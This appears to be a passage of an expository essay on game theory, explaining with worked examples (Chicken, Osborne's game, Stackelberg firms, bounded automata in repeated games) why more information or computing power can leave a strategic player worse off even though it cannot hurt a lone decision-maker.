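# When greater reasoning power makes an agent worse at strategic interaction

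## Why extra knowledge cannot hurt a lone decision-maker but can hurt a player

Decision theory studies an agent that chooses alone, so its result depends only on its own choice and chance. Game theory studies games, in which each player's result also depends on what the others choose. A lone agent cannot expect to lose from free information or extra thinking, because it can ignore both. But a player in a game can lose from either, because the other players may act differently once they know what it knows or can work out. A small game called Chicken shows the difference.

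Two drivers, Ann and Ben, speed towards each other down the middle of a narrow road. Each can swerve or go straight. In the table, Ann's payoff comes first.

| | Ben swerves | Ben goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann swerves** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Ann goes straight** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose Ben pulls off his steering wheel and throws it out of the window while Ann watches. He will now go straight whatever she does, so Ann gets 1 if she swerves and 0 if she doesn't. She swerves, and Ben gets 4. If neither driver could see the other, each could expect 2 (the calculation is below). Seeing Ben therefore leaves Ann one point worse off. She would have done better with her windscreen painted over, provided Ben knew about the paint.

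### The basic terms

A best response is the choice that gives a player most, given what the others do. Ann's best response to a Ben who goes straight is to swerve, and her best response to a Ben who swerves is to go straight. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each is a best response to the rest. The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* puts the same idea in terms of beliefs: each player acts optimally given what it believes about the others, and those beliefs are correct. In symbols, if $\sigma_i^*$ is player $i$'s strategy and $\sigma_{-i}^*$ stands for everyone else's, then for every alternative $\sigma_i$

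$$u_i(\sigma_i^*, \sigma_{-i}^*) \ge u_i(\sigma_i, \sigma_{-i}^*).$$

Chicken has two equilibria in which one driver swerves and the other goes straight. It also has a third, in mixed strategies, which means that the players choose at random with fixed probabilities. Say Ben swerves with probability $p$. Ann then expects $3p + 1(1-p) = 1 + 2p$ from swerving and $4p$ from going straight. The two are equal at $p = 1/2$, where both give her 2. The same holds for Ben, so if each driver swerves half the time, neither can gain by changing. (They also crash a quarter of the time, which is why the payoff is so far below 3.)

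The value of information is a player's expected payoff with a piece of information minus its expected payoff without it. For Ann, seeing Ben move first has a value of 1 − 2 = −1. This figure assumes that the drivers would otherwise play the mixed equilibrium, which seems the natural starting point because nothing distinguishes them. If Ann had instead been counting on Ben to swerve, she would lose 3 from seeing him move first, and if she had been going to swerve anyway, she would lose nothing. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (Bertschinger, Wolpert and colleagues, 2014) treats this as a general difficulty. A game may have several equilibria both before and after a change in what the players know, and then there is no well-defined way to choose which pair to compare. The difficulty doesn't arise for an agent on its own, nor does it arise in every game. Some games have a single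 reasonable equilibrium before the change and a single one after it, and the better-informed player still loses.

The prisoner's dilemma also comes up constantly in this subject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) has a version in which Bill has a blue cap and would prefer a red one, Rose has a red cap and would prefer a blue one, and each must either keep the cap or hand it over. Suppose each player's own cap is worth 1 to that player and the other's cap is worth 2. Each gets 2 if both hand over their caps and 1 if both keep them. A player who keeps a cap and also receives one gets 3, and the other player gets 0. Keeping is better by 1 whatever the other does, so both keep and end up with 1 when they could have had 2. This is the simplest social dilemma, a game in which each player gains by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. Rose's best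 response is the same whatever Bill does, so in a single round seeing his choice first makes no difference to her. In Chicken, the best response depends on the other driver's move, which gives Ben something to exploit.

Finally, a fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. This is a stronger condition than everyone knowing it, and the difference can matter a lot. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), some diners at a barbecue have sauce on their faces, and each can see every face except their own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and that he will ring a bell repeatedly until the messy diners have wiped their faces. If two people are messy, everyone already knew that at least one was. Nobody moves at the first ring. Each messy diner sees only one other messy face and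 reasons that its owner would have wiped it at the first ring if it were the only one. Each therefore concludes that their own face is messy too, and both wipe their faces at the second ring. With $k$ messy diners, it takes $k$ rings. The announcement gave the diners no new information about anyone's face, but it changed what they did because it changed what they knew about each other's knowledge.

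### Good's theorem

The result for a lone agent is usually named after I. J. Good, a British statistician who proved it in a three-page note in 1967, but it is older than that. In *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, Torsell (2024) finds forerunners in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey, a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson, and Leonard Savage's *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954).

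Hosiasson wrote about a photographer who must decide whether to travel to a country town on Sunday, but can take his pictures only in fine weather. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of fine weather is 60%. The trip earns him 100 if it is fine and costs him 60 if it rains, and staying at home gives 0. Without further information he expects 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 60 = 36 from going, so he goes.

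Now he can read a free forecast that is right 80% of the time, whatever the weather turns out to be. There are two cases:

- The forecast is "fine". Going contributes (0.6 × 0.8 × 100) − (0.4 × 0.2 × 60) = 43.2 to his overall expectation.
- The forecast is "rain". Going contributes (0.6 × 0.2 × 100) − (0.4 × 0.8 × 60) = −7.2, and staying contributes 0.

The two figures for going add up to 36, which is what the photographer expects if he goes without seeing a forecast. If he has read the forecast, he can stay at home when it predicts rain, which raises his expected payoff to 43.2, so the forecast is worth 7.2 to him. If it were right only 60% of the time, he would do best to travel even after a forecast of rain, and it would be worth 0, the lowest value it could have for him.

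The general proof has the same shape. Let $P(s)$ be the probability of state $s$, $P(e \mid s)$ the probability of observing $e$ in that state, and $u(a,s)$ the utility of act $a$ in that state. Write

$$f(a,e) = \sum_s P(s)\,P(e \mid s)\,u(a,s)$$

for what act $a$ contributes to expected utility in the cases where the observation turns out to be $e$. An agent that does not look has to pick one act for all observations, and gets $\max_a \sum_e f(a,e)$. An agent that looks can pick a fresh act for each, and gets $\sum_e \max_a f(a,e)$. Let $a_0$ be the best act without looking. For every $e$, $\max_a f(a,e) \ge f(a_0,e)$, because $a_0$ is one of the acts over which the maximum runs. Adding up over all $e$ gives

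$$\sum_e \max_a f(a,e) \;\ge\; \max_a \sum_e f(a,e).$$

Choosing the best act after each observation gives an expected payoff at least as high as choosing the best single act in advance. The two payoffs are equal only when one act is best after every possible observation, as with the poor forecast.

Extra knowledge cannot hurt a lone decision-maker because, as Savage put it in a line Wheeler quotes in *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too*, "the person is free to ignore the observation." The mathematician David Blackwell proved a related result. As Bertschinger and colleagues recount it, adding noise to a signal can never raise a lone agent's expected utility, and this is the only kind of change for which that always holds.

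The proof assumes that the observation takes no money, time or effort, that the agent will choose the best act afterwards, that its preferences stay the same, and that it revises its beliefs by the ordinary rules of probability. It also uses the same $P(s)$ on both sides of the inequality, which assumes that looking does not change the odds. For example, the photographer's reading the forecast does not affect whether it rains. Philosophers call this assumption act-state independence.

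Wheeler thinks the theorem claims less than people suppose, even for a lone agent, because it assumes the agent can put a single number on every uncertainty. He says he would pay at most 10 euros for a ticket worth 100 if Germany wins the next World Cup, but would want at least 90 to sell one, and he sees nothing irrational in that gap. For agents with beliefs like these, new evidence can widen the gap whichever way it comes out, so turning down free information can make sense. This limits the theorem, but it is separate from the problem in games, where extra knowledge can hurt even agents with precise probabilities.

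Good went a little way towards extending his result from extra facts to extra thinking. Torsell reports that Good treated the evidence an agent already holds as a record, and consulting that record as one more free observation. Working out the consequences of what one knows seems similar, since an agent that has thought for another hour can still act on its first answer. This is only an analogy, because the theorem describes an agent that has already drawn every logical consequence of its beliefs. But the analogy seems good enough for an agent on its own, as long as thinking is free and nobody else is watching.

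### What goes wrong in a game

For Ann, the uncertain state of the world is Ben's move. Suppose Ben tosses a coin, as in the mixed equilibrium, and Ann secretly sees the result before she chooses. When he swerves, she goes straight and gets 4. When he goes straight, she swerves and gets 1. Her expected payoff rises from 2 to 2.5, as Good's theorem requires. Her looking does not change the odds of Ben's move, so the proof applies to her as it does to the photographer.

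Once Ben knows that Ann can see him and that he moves first, he has no reason to toss a coin. He gets 4 if he goes straight, because she will swerve, and 1 if he swerves, because she will go straight. So he goes straight every time, and Ann gets 1. Good's proof is still valid for any fixed probability that Ben swerves. But that probability falls from 1/2 to 0 when Ben knows Ann can see him, so the proof does not show that seeing him makes her better off.

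Once Ann has seen Ben's choice, ignoring it and behaving as she did before is no longer in her interest. If she tosses her coin when Ben is certain to go straight, she expects 0.5, but she can get 1 by swerving. Ben can work this out, so he won't believe her if she announces that she plans to ignore him. Bertschinger and colleagues describe the same problem for two firms that choose how much to produce. When they choose at the same time, they earn equal profits. When one firm sees the other's output before choosing its own, the leader produces more, the follower's best response is to produce less, and the follower earns less than before. The follower would like to commit to its old output, but it cannot do so credibly.

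So extra information can hurt a player only if other players know about it and can respond to it, and the player cannot commit to ignoring it. The players' interests must also overlap somewhat. Ben's trick works because he and Ann both want to avoid the crash. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, a player's old equilibrium strategy guarantees at least its old payoff whatever the opponent does, including reacting to the new information. The player can keep using that strategy, so the extra information cannot hurt it.

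### Secret or known, one or all, own loss or joint loss

Whether the other players know that a player has extra information is perhaps the most important distinction in the subject. Neyman (1991), in *The positive value of information*, objected that the usual examples compare equilibria of two different games, one in which everybody knows that the player has the information and one in which everybody knows that it does not. He argued that the comparison should be made within one larger game, in which the others are unsure which situation they are in. In that game, if only one player's information improves, that player cannot be worse off in equilibrium.

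In Chicken, suppose Ben assigns probability $q$ to Ann being able to see him. Against a sighted Ann, he gains 3 by going straight (4 instead of 1). Against a blind Ann, he loses at most 1 by going straight (0 instead of 1, if she goes straight too). So when $3q > 1 - q$, or $q > 1/4$, he goes straight whatever he expects a blind Ann to do. A sighted Ann then swerves and gets 1. A blind Ann can work out what Ben will do, so she swerves and gets 1 too. When $q$ is below 1/4, there is an equilibrium in which Ben still swerves half the time, and Ann expects 2 if blind and 2.5 if sighted. For a given belief of Ben's, Ann therefore does at least as well sighted as blind.

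On Neyman's argument, the loss comes from what Ben believes. Ann's payoff still drops from 2 to 1 as Ben's suspicion grows, but she would lose exactly as much if she could not see at all and Ben suspected that she could. Liu's *Common Knowledge, Ambiguity, and the Value of Information in Games* reaches a compatible result by a different route: players may assign a negative value to free information, and relaxing the assumption of common knowledge can restore the non-negative value.

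It also matters whether one player or every player gains the extra power, and whether the loss falls on the player who gained it or on the whole group. In Chicken, only Ann is worse off. The drivers' combined expected payoff rises from 4 when neither can see to 5 when Ann is known to see, because they no longer crash.

Extra knowledge can also leave both players worse off. Suppose two players start with 3 points each, and each must press one of two buttons. One button gives the presser 1 point and takes 3 from the other player. The other button does nothing. If neither player can tell the buttons apart, each presses the harmful one half the time and expects 3 + 0.5 − 1.5 = 2. If the buttons are labeled for both players, each presses the harmful one and ends with 3 + 1 − 3 = 1. If only one player can read the labels, that player expects 2.5 and the other 0.5. These payoffs form a prisoner's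 dilemma, with learning to read the labels in the place of keeping the cap. Each player gains by learning, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither learned. Secrecy would not help here, because these players lose when both act on what they have learned, whereas Ann lost because Ben reacted to what he knew about her.

Extra information can also hurt players in more general settings. *Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) includes a game outside the zero-sum class in which two teams act under uncertainty about a number between 0 and 1. When nobody can observe the number, each team's average action settles at 1/2. When everybody can observe it, the averages follow the number, and every member of both teams does worse. Bertschinger and colleagues proved that, unless one restricts which changes count, in almost any game some small change to what the players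 can observe would give a player less information and a higher payoff. They also worked out when a change can do this for all players at once. These results establish only what is possible, and don't indicate how often a realistic improvement in information would be harmful.

The examples so far have mostly been about information, meaning the facts an agent has. Reasoning power also includes computation, which is what an agent can work out from those facts (including what other agents will do), and foresight, which is how many moves ahead it can look. For all three, we need to ask who knows about the extra power, who has it, and who bears the loss. In practice, though, a lack of information is easier to prove than a lack of computation. Ann can leave a letter unopened and show Ben the unbroken seal, but she would find it much harder to show him that she has not worked out what he is going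 to do.

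## Information that lowers the payoff of the player who has it

Ann lost in Chicken because she could see Ben's move. A player can also lose by learning a fact that nobody chose, such as the quality of a used car. Wheeler reprints an example from a 2003 textbook by the economist Martin Osborne. Unlike Chicken, Osborne's game has exactly one equilibrium before the player learns the fact and exactly one afterwards, so the loss doesn't depend on which equilibria one compares.

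### Osborne's example

Two players, Row and Column, choose at the same time. Row picks T or B, and Column picks L, M or R. The world is in one of two states, each with probability 1/2, and ε is a number between 0 and 1/2. Row's payoff is listed first.

| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **State 1, Row plays T** | 1, 2ε | 1, 0 | 1, 3ε |
| **State 1, Row plays B** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
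| **State 2, Row plays T** | 1, 2ε | 1, 3ε | 1, 0 |
| **State 2, Row plays B** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

L is the safe choice for Column because it gives the same payoff in both states. R gives 1.5 times L's payoff in state 1 and nothing in state 2, and M does the reverse.

Suppose first that neither player knows the state, and that Row plays T with probability $p$. Let $x = (1-p) + \varepsilon p$, which is always positive. Column's expected payoff is $2x$ from L and $1.5x$ from either M or R, since M and R each give $3x$ on average in the right state and 0 in the wrong one. Column therefore plays L whatever it thinks Row will do. Row can work this out, so it plays B, which gives it 2 against L, while T gives it 1. Each player gets 2.

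Now suppose Column learns the state before choosing, and Row knows this but doesn't learn the state itself. Column can now pick the right gamble and get $3x$, which beats $2x$, so it never plays L. Against M or R, Row gets 0 from B and 1 from T, so Row switches to T. That lowers $x$ from 1 to ε, and Column gets 3ε. If ε is 0.1, Column's payoff falls from 2 to 0.3. Row's payoff also falls, from 2 to 1.

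The value of the information to Column is therefore 3ε − 2, which is below −0.5 for every permitted ε. If Column had learned the state in secret, Row would have kept playing B and Column would have got 3, so the information would have been worth +1. If Column promised to keep playing L after learning the state, and Row believed the promise and played B, Column would gain 1 by breaking it.

Wheeler suggests reading the two states as a car that is more likely to be good and a car that is more likely to be bad. He compares the example with George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad but know that the dealer can. They may therefore refuse to pay more than the price of a bad car, and the dealer's expertise then prevents sales that both sides would have liked. Dealers have responded by certifying their cars and offering warranties, which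 brings the buyer's knowledge closer to their own. Osborne's example suggests that making the dealer as ignorant as the buyer could also help.

### A firm that can see its rival's output

The case of two firms choosing how much to produce differs because the losing firm learns its rival's move. Suppose the firms produce $q_1$ and $q_2$ at no cost, and the market price is $12 - q_1 - q_2$.

If they choose at the same time (Cournot competition), firm 1 earns $q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$. For a given $q_2$, this is highest at $q_1 = (12 - q_2)/2$. Firm 2's best response has the same form, and both conditions hold only when each firm produces 4. The price is then 4 and each firm earns 16.

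Now let firm 2 see firm 1's output before choosing its own (Stackelberg competition). Firm 1 knows that firm 2 will respond with $(12 - q_1)/2$, which will leave a price of $(12 - q_1)/2$. So firm 1 earns

$$q_1 \cdot \frac{12 - q_1}{2},$$

which is highest at $q_1 = 6$. Firm 2 responds with 3, and the price is 3. The leader earns 18 and the follower earns 9, so being able to see its rival has cost the follower 7.

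The follower had no use for this information. When the firms chose at the same time, it correctly expected its rival to produce 4, and it would still have produced 4 if it had been able to check. Seeing the rival's output matters only because the rival reacts to being observed. In Osborne's example, by contrast, the information was useful to Column for any fixed behavior by Row, yet having it still left Column worse off.

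The follower also comes quite close to being able to resist. If it sees the leader produce 6 and stubbornly produces 4 anyway, the price falls to 2. The follower earns 8 instead of 9, and the leader earns 12 instead of 18. A leader that expected this would produce 4, and both would be back at 16. But once the leader has produced 6, the follower prefers 9 to 8, and the leader knows it. (All of this assumes that the follower sees the output clearly, since even a little noise can undo the leader's advantage.)

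### Act-state dependence and Neyman's objection

One of the two main accounts of what goes wrong in these examples is that they break a premise of Good's theorem, that looking doesn't change the odds. Row is certain to play B if Column stays ignorant and T if Column learns, so the odds depend on whether Column looks. Wheeler, who cites 2008 work by Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld, attributes the loss to this act-state dependence. Ponssard's *On the Concept of the Value of Information in Competitive Situations* made a similar point in the 1970s, that when a player investigates nature, its competitors, who are also part of its environment, may change as a result.

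The second is Neyman's objection that Column's two payoffs, 2 and 3ε, come from two different games. To compare them within one game, suppose Row assigns probability $q$ to Column knowing the state. Column plays L if it doesn't know the state and picks the correct gamble if it does. Row therefore expects $2(1-q)$ from B and 1 from T.

- If $q$ is below 1/2, Row plays B. Column gets 2 if it doesn't know the state and 3 if it does.
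- If $q$ is above 1/2, Row plays T. Column gets 2ε if it doesn't know the state and 3ε if it does.

Whatever Row believes, knowing the state raises Column's payoff by half, which fits Neyman's theorem. Later authors stress the role of secrecy. Amir and Lazzati (2016), in *Endogenous information acquisition in Bayesian games with strategic complementarities*, describe the theorem as being about a player's information "of which his rivals are not aware". Lehrer and Rosenberg (2003), in *Information and Its Value in Zero-Sum Repeated Games*, take Neyman's point to be that a player might refuse information because the other players would know the player was receiving it.

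When Column learns the state openly, Column finds out the state and Row finds out that Column knows it. Neyman's theorem shows that the first change can't hurt Column, and act-state dependence explains how the second one can. The two accounts agree on the calculations but differ on whether the second change should count towards the value of information. Neyman's claim that one cannot tenably compare the two games seems too strong here. If somebody offers Column the information in front of Row, Column has to choose between those two games, and it should turn the offer down.

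If Row can't see whether Column has looked, Neyman's theorem is the better guide, but Column still ends up worse off. Suppose everyone knows that Column can look up the state for free and unobserved. Whatever Row does, looking gives Column $3x$ instead of $2x$, so Column looks. Row expects this and plays T, and Column gets 3ε, just as if it had looked in public. Having the opportunity to look is enough to hurt Column, which can get back to 2 only by showing Row that it hasn't looked.

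A penalty for looking can help Column. Suppose looking reduces Column's payoff by $c$, and everyone knows this. Looking is then worthwhile only if the gain from it, $x$, is more than $c$. When $c$ is between ε and 1, neither player can settle on a single choice. If Row always plays B, Column looks, and Row would then rather play T. But Column doesn't look if Row always plays T, so Row would rather play B. In equilibrium Column looks half the time, and Row mixes so that $x = c$, which gives Column an expected payoff of $2c$. With ε at 0.1, Column expects 0.3 when there is no penalty, 1 when the penalty is 0.5, and 2 when it is more than 1. Over most of this range Column benefits from a larger penalty, because Row has more reason to expect Column to stay ignorant.

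Amir and Lazzati suggest assuming that players learn in secret when nobody can verify how good another player's information is, the players can't communicate, and little time passes between learning and acting. They study games in which each player wants to do more of something when the others do more of it, as when a firm wants to raise its price because its competitors raise theirs. In these games, a better secret signal never lowers a player's payoff before subtracting the cost of the signal. It helps the player predict what the others will do as well as what the world is like. They knew of no comparably general treatment of the case where players learn openly.

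### Games in which more information is safe

Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (1997), in *'I Don't Want to Know !'*, give examples in which information helps everyone, only the player who receives it, only the player who doesn't, or nobody. In the example of the two firms, it helps only the player who doesn't receive it, since the leader gains 2 while the follower loses 7. In Osborne's example, both players lose.

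The main exception is zero-sum games, in which a player's own extra information can't hurt that player, although information given to both players can. *What restrictions do Bayesian games impose on the value of information?* (Lehrer and Rosenberg, 2003) gives an example in which player 1 chooses top or bottom, player 2 chooses left or right, and player 1 sometimes wins a point from player 2. Suppose the game has two equally likely states. In state 1, player 1 wins the point only if the choices are top and left. In state 2, player 1 wins it if the choices are top and left or bottom and right.

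- If neither player knows the state, top-left is worth 1 on average and bottom-right is worth 1/2. Player 1 does best to play top a third of the time, which guarantees an average of 1/3.
- If only player 1 knows, it can play top in state 1 and bottom in state 2. This gives it an average of 1/2 whether player 2 goes left or right.
- If both know, player 2 always goes right in state 1 and pays nothing. In state 2 the best either can do is to choose at random, and player 1 gets 1/2. The average over the two states is 1/4.

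So a public announcement of the state would lower player 1's payoff from 1/3 to 1/4, even though the game is zero-sum. The loss comes from player 2 learning the state. Player 1 would also get 1/4 if only player 2 knew the state, so player 1's own knowledge would not lower its payoff.

Lehrer and Rosenberg prove that in zero-sum games, information given to both players can help or hurt a given player by any amount, and can switch between helping and hurting as the players learn more. Their paper on repeated games considers two players who see each other's moves over many rounds, so an informed player may reveal its private information by acting on it. Even so, one signal is at least as good for the informed player as another in every such game exactly when the first is more informative, which extends Blackwell's result for a single agent.

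Information can also be safe when the players want the same thing. In *Positive value of information in games*, Bassan, Gossner and colleagues (2003) study games where, once the players have the information, some outcome gives every player their highest available payoff. They prove that this outcome is an equilibrium, and that no equilibrium with less information gives any player more. Suppose two friends want to meet at whichever of two restaurants is open, and each gets 1 if they do. Each can get 1 if both know which restaurant is open, but can expect at most 1/2 if neither knows and the two are equally likely to be open. Blackwell's one-player setting is a special case, because a single player always has a highest available payoff.

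Under the theorem, the good outcome is an equilibrium, but the players aren't guaranteed to reach it. The theorem's condition also fails in Osborne's example. An informed Column can get at most 3, which leaves Row with 0, and Row can get at most 2, which requires Column to pass up the 3. Bassan and colleagues prove a partial converse. For any range of possible payoffs in which no single combination is best for everyone, one can construct a game with those payoffs in which some player strictly prefers an equilibrium with less information to every equilibrium with more. The payoffs alone therefore can't rule out harm from information, though information need not be harmful in every such game.

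Kamien, Tauman and Zamir (1990), in *On the value of information in a strategic conflict*, study what information is worth to a "maven", an outsider who knows something that matters to the players and can decide what to tell them. The maven can make some outcomes the only Nash equilibrium by choosing what to reveal, and they derive a formula for the value of the maven's information from the set of these outcomes. In Osborne's example, a maven who knows the state can keep both players' payoffs at 2 by saying nothing, or reduce Row's to 1 and Column's to 3ε by telling Column the state in front of Row. Row would pay up to 1 for the maven's silence and Column up to 2 − 3ε, so an outsider could make money from information that neither player wants revealed. Taneva and Wiseman, in *Strategic Ignorance and Information Design*, study a limit on this power, which is that players may publicly refuse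 to look at what they are sent.

### Better informed than the other player, and worse off

*On Fundamental versus Strategic Uncertainty* (Awaya and Krishna, 2020) describes a game in which the player who knows more earns less than the other. Two players each decide whether to invest. A player who stays out gets 0. If both invest, each gets θ, and a player who invests alone gets θ − 1. Suppose θ is −1, 0.75 or 2, with equal probability. (The middle value can be anything between 1/2 and 1.) One player, the insider, knows θ, while the outsider gets only a good or a bad signal. The signal is always bad when θ is −1, always good when θ is 2, and equally likely to be either when θ is 0.75.

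The insider stays out when θ is −1 and invests when θ is 2, whatever the outsider does. After a bad signal, the outsider thinks there is a two-thirds chance that θ is −1, so it stays out. After a good signal, it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that θ is 2 and expects at least 1.25 from investing, so it invests.

When θ is 0.75, the insider knows that the outsider will invest half the time, so it expects (0.5 × 0.75) − (0.5 × 0.25) = 0.25 from investing, and it invests. The outsider gets 0.75 half the time and 0 otherwise, an average of 0.375. The players do equally well in the other two states, so over all three the insider expects 0.75 and the outsider about 0.79.

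The insider does worse because it sometimes invests alone, which the outsider never does. Awaya and Krishna describe this as a difference between uncertainty about the world and uncertainty about the other player. The insider knows θ exactly, but when θ is 0.75 it can't tell what the outsider will do. An outsider with a good signal is unsure about θ but can be certain that the insider will invest. Awaya and Krishna prove a similar result when θ can take any value, provided that θ varies enough and the outsider's signal switches fairly sharply from bad to good between 1/2 and 1. If the switch comes below 1/2 and is sharp enough, the insider does better.

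Awaya and Krishna point out that their result is not about the value of information to a player. If the insider were known to have no information about θ, it would still invest, but its expected payoff would fall from 0.75 to about 0.08. If it could see the outsider's signal as well as θ, its expected payoff would be about 0.79, the same as the outsider's. So knowing θ is very useful to the insider, and its disadvantage comes from not knowing the outsider's signal.

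### Do people turn down harmful information?

In theory, a player who is publicly offered harmful information should refuse it. Jamison and Karlan (2008), in *When Curiosity Kills the Profits*, tested whether people do. They recruited 124 participants at the University of California, Berkeley, and 108 stayed for the main part of the experiment, an auction. In each of ten rounds, the computer paired participants at random and told each how much an imaginary piece of art was worth to them. Both made sealed bids, and the higher bidder won the art and earned its value to them minus their bid. In one version, both bidders saw both values, and in the other, each saw only their own.

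Bidding should be more competitive when both bidders can see both values. If the art is worth 60 to each bidder and both know it, either could outbid any offer below 60 and still make a profit, so both bid 60 and earn nothing. If neither knows the other's value, both bid less than 60, because winning at 60 would earn nothing. The values in the experiment were not always equal, but in each round both came from the same range (45 to 65, for example), and the range moved between rounds, so high values tended to occur together. In that case, standard theory predicts lower average profits for bidders who can see both values, whereas it predicts equal average profits in the two versions if the values are independent of each other.

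Participants earned more when they couldn't see each other's values. But when Jamison and Karlan asked them beforehand which version they preferred, about half chose the one with more information and said they would pay for it. An earlier, less carefully designed run with 246 students in Durban, South Africa, gave very similar results.

Jamison and Karlan suspected that some people dislike unknown odds enough to want information for its own sake. Before the auction, they asked participants to bet on drawing a red ball from one of two urns, one with a known mix of red and black balls and the other with an unknown mix. Participants who were more averse to the unknown urn were also more likely to want to see both values in the auction. This is only a correlation, and some participants may have failed to foresee how the information would affect the bidding, since they had to choose before playing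 any rounds.

The experiment also differs from Osborne's example because both players received the information. The sums that participants said they would pay are weak evidence. Each participant named an amount, and the computer then assigned a version at random. Participants who got the version they wanted paid the amount they had named, and those who didn't received it. If the two versions were equally likely, the expected payment was zero whatever the amount, so a participant who cared only about expected earnings had no financial reason to name one sum over another, or even to state their preference truthfully. The finding that the extra information lowered profits doesn't have this problem, because versions were assigned at random.

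## Computing power: when the stronger player adapts and the weaker one gains

A player that can compute another's move is in much the same position as Ann, who could see Ben's. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) illustrates this with a game that Vladimir Slepnev described in 2011. A human and a machine each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives its own number in dollars. Otherwise both receive nothing. Games of this kind, in which two players each claim a share of a total, are called demand games.

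The machine can simulate the human completely. The human doesn't know how the machine works, but she has heard that it is a very good predictor. She reasons that if she decides on 9, the machine will foresee this and write 1, because a dollar is better than nothing. So she writes 9 and the machine writes 1. (If she wrote 10, the machine would get nothing whatever it wrote, so she couldn't rely on it to write 0.)

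Any two numbers that add up to 10 form a Nash equilibrium, including 5 and 5, which two players who can't predict each other might well settle on. The machine gets 4 less than it would from an even split because the human knows it can predict her. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that more predictive power can harm an agent, and they liken the human's position to that of a player who moves first. To gain this advantage, she needs to know only that the machine will adapt to whatever she does, while the machine needs a full model of her.

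### A bounded player in a repeated game

*Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* (Gilboa and Samet, 1989) studies a case where the stronger player has to learn how the weaker one behaves. Two players play the same game infinitely many times, and each cares only about its long-run average payoff. The stronger player can use any strategy, however complicated. The weaker player is bounded, meaning that its strategy must fit a limit on memory or computation. Here, it must be a finite automaton, a program with a fixed number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the opponent's move then determines the next state. In a game with two moves, an automaton needs two states to copy the opponent's last move, but no finite automaton can keep a complete record of the opponent's moves, because that would take infinitely many states.

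Gilboa and Samet also require the automaton to be connected, which means the opponent can bring it from any state to any other with suitable moves. As Fortnow and Whang explain in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, this rules out "vengeful" strategies, which punish a player forever for something it did early on. Suppose one automaton swerves forever if Ann swerves in the first round and otherwise goes straight forever, while another does the reverse, so that no first move is right against both. Against a connected automaton, Ann can always undo an early mistake.

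Gilboa and Samet prove that the stronger player therefore has a dominant strategy, one that does at least as well as any other against every connected automaton. Roughly, the player can assume that the automaton has only a few states, test it until it knows how an automaton of that size would behave, and play the best response for a long time. It then repeats this with higher and higher limits on the number of states, and eventually the limit covers the automaton's actual size. If the stretches between tests grow fast enough, testing takes up a vanishing share of the rounds and doesn't affect the long-run average payoff.

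The weaker player knows that the stronger player will adapt to whatever automaton it picks, so it can pick the one whose best response suits it most. Gilboa and Samet call this "blackmail" and show that it works in some games.

Repeated Chicken is one of them. Suppose Ben is the bounded player and the payoffs are the same as before. He picks an automaton with a single state, which goes straight every time. Ann may test it and crash a few times, but nothing she does changes its behavior, so her best response is to swerve in every round. Ben averages 4 and Ann averages 1. She could have guaranteed herself 1 against any opponent by always swerving, so her extra computing power hasn't improved her payoff.

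Ben never has to punish Ann, because going straight is all the pressure he needs. In other games the automaton needs an explicit threat. Suppose Bill and Rose face their choice about the caps every day, with the same payoffs as before (2 each for swapping, 1 each for keeping, and 3 and 0 if only one keeps), and Bill picks an automaton with four states:

- As long as Rose always hands over her cap, Bill hands over his for two days and keeps it on the third, then starts again.
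- If Rose ever keeps hers, Bill keeps his until she has handed hers over twice in a row. He then goes back to the start of the cycle.

Rose averages (2 + 2 + 0)/3, or about 1.33, if she always hands over her cap. If she triggers the punishment, the best she can do is keep her cap on the second day of each cycle, which gives her 2, 3, 0 and 0 over four days, an average of 1.25. If she always keeps it, she averages 1. So she complies, and Bill averages (2 + 2 + 3)/3, or about 2.33, which is more than the 2 he would get from full cooperation. With longer cycles and suitable punishments, he could push his average close to 2.5 and hers close to 1.

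Even if Ann and Ben could both use any strategy, Ben going straight forever and Ann swerving forever would still be an equilibrium. But there would be many others, such as taking turns, and Ben couldn't know which one Ann expected. Neither would have a dominant strategy, because each might be facing a vengeful opponent. The limit on Ben makes Ann's behavior predictable. The limit applies only to the strategy Ben runs, and he still has to be clever enough to choose a good one.

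### How hard it is to adapt

The theorem allows the stronger player unlimited time to learn, and Fortnow and Whang show that learning can take a very long time. Suppose Bill's automaton keeps its cap until Rose has played one particular sequence of 30 moves, then hands over the cap for as long as she keeps hers. This takes only 31 states, but for any strategy Rose uses, there is some sequence she won't have tried in the first billion or so rounds. In Matching Pennies, where one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ, learning is much faster, and the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially with the number of states. The learner can win any round by predicting the automaton's move, so the automaton has no way to reward or punish what the learner did earlier.

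Against opponents more powerful than automata, the stronger player may not have a best response. Fortnow and Whang describe an efficient program that offers a reward that grows the longer the other player waits, but gives nothing during the wait. However long the other player waits before collecting, waiting a little longer would have been better. Against another of their programs, which plays the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the best possible average payoff is 4, but no strategy that a computer can carry out averages more than 2.5.

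So a weaker player that wants its opponent to adapt should be easy to learn. Ben's automaton is about as easy as possible, since it has only one state and so always does the same thing.

### When being unable to do something is a threat

In *I'd Rather Stay Stupid*, Seeman (2013) gets a similar result without repetition or learning. Two players each decide whether to factor a large number. A player who factors it gets 1 and a player who leaves it to the other gets 3, but if neither factors it, both lose 10. This is a version of Chicken, with factoring in place of swerving.

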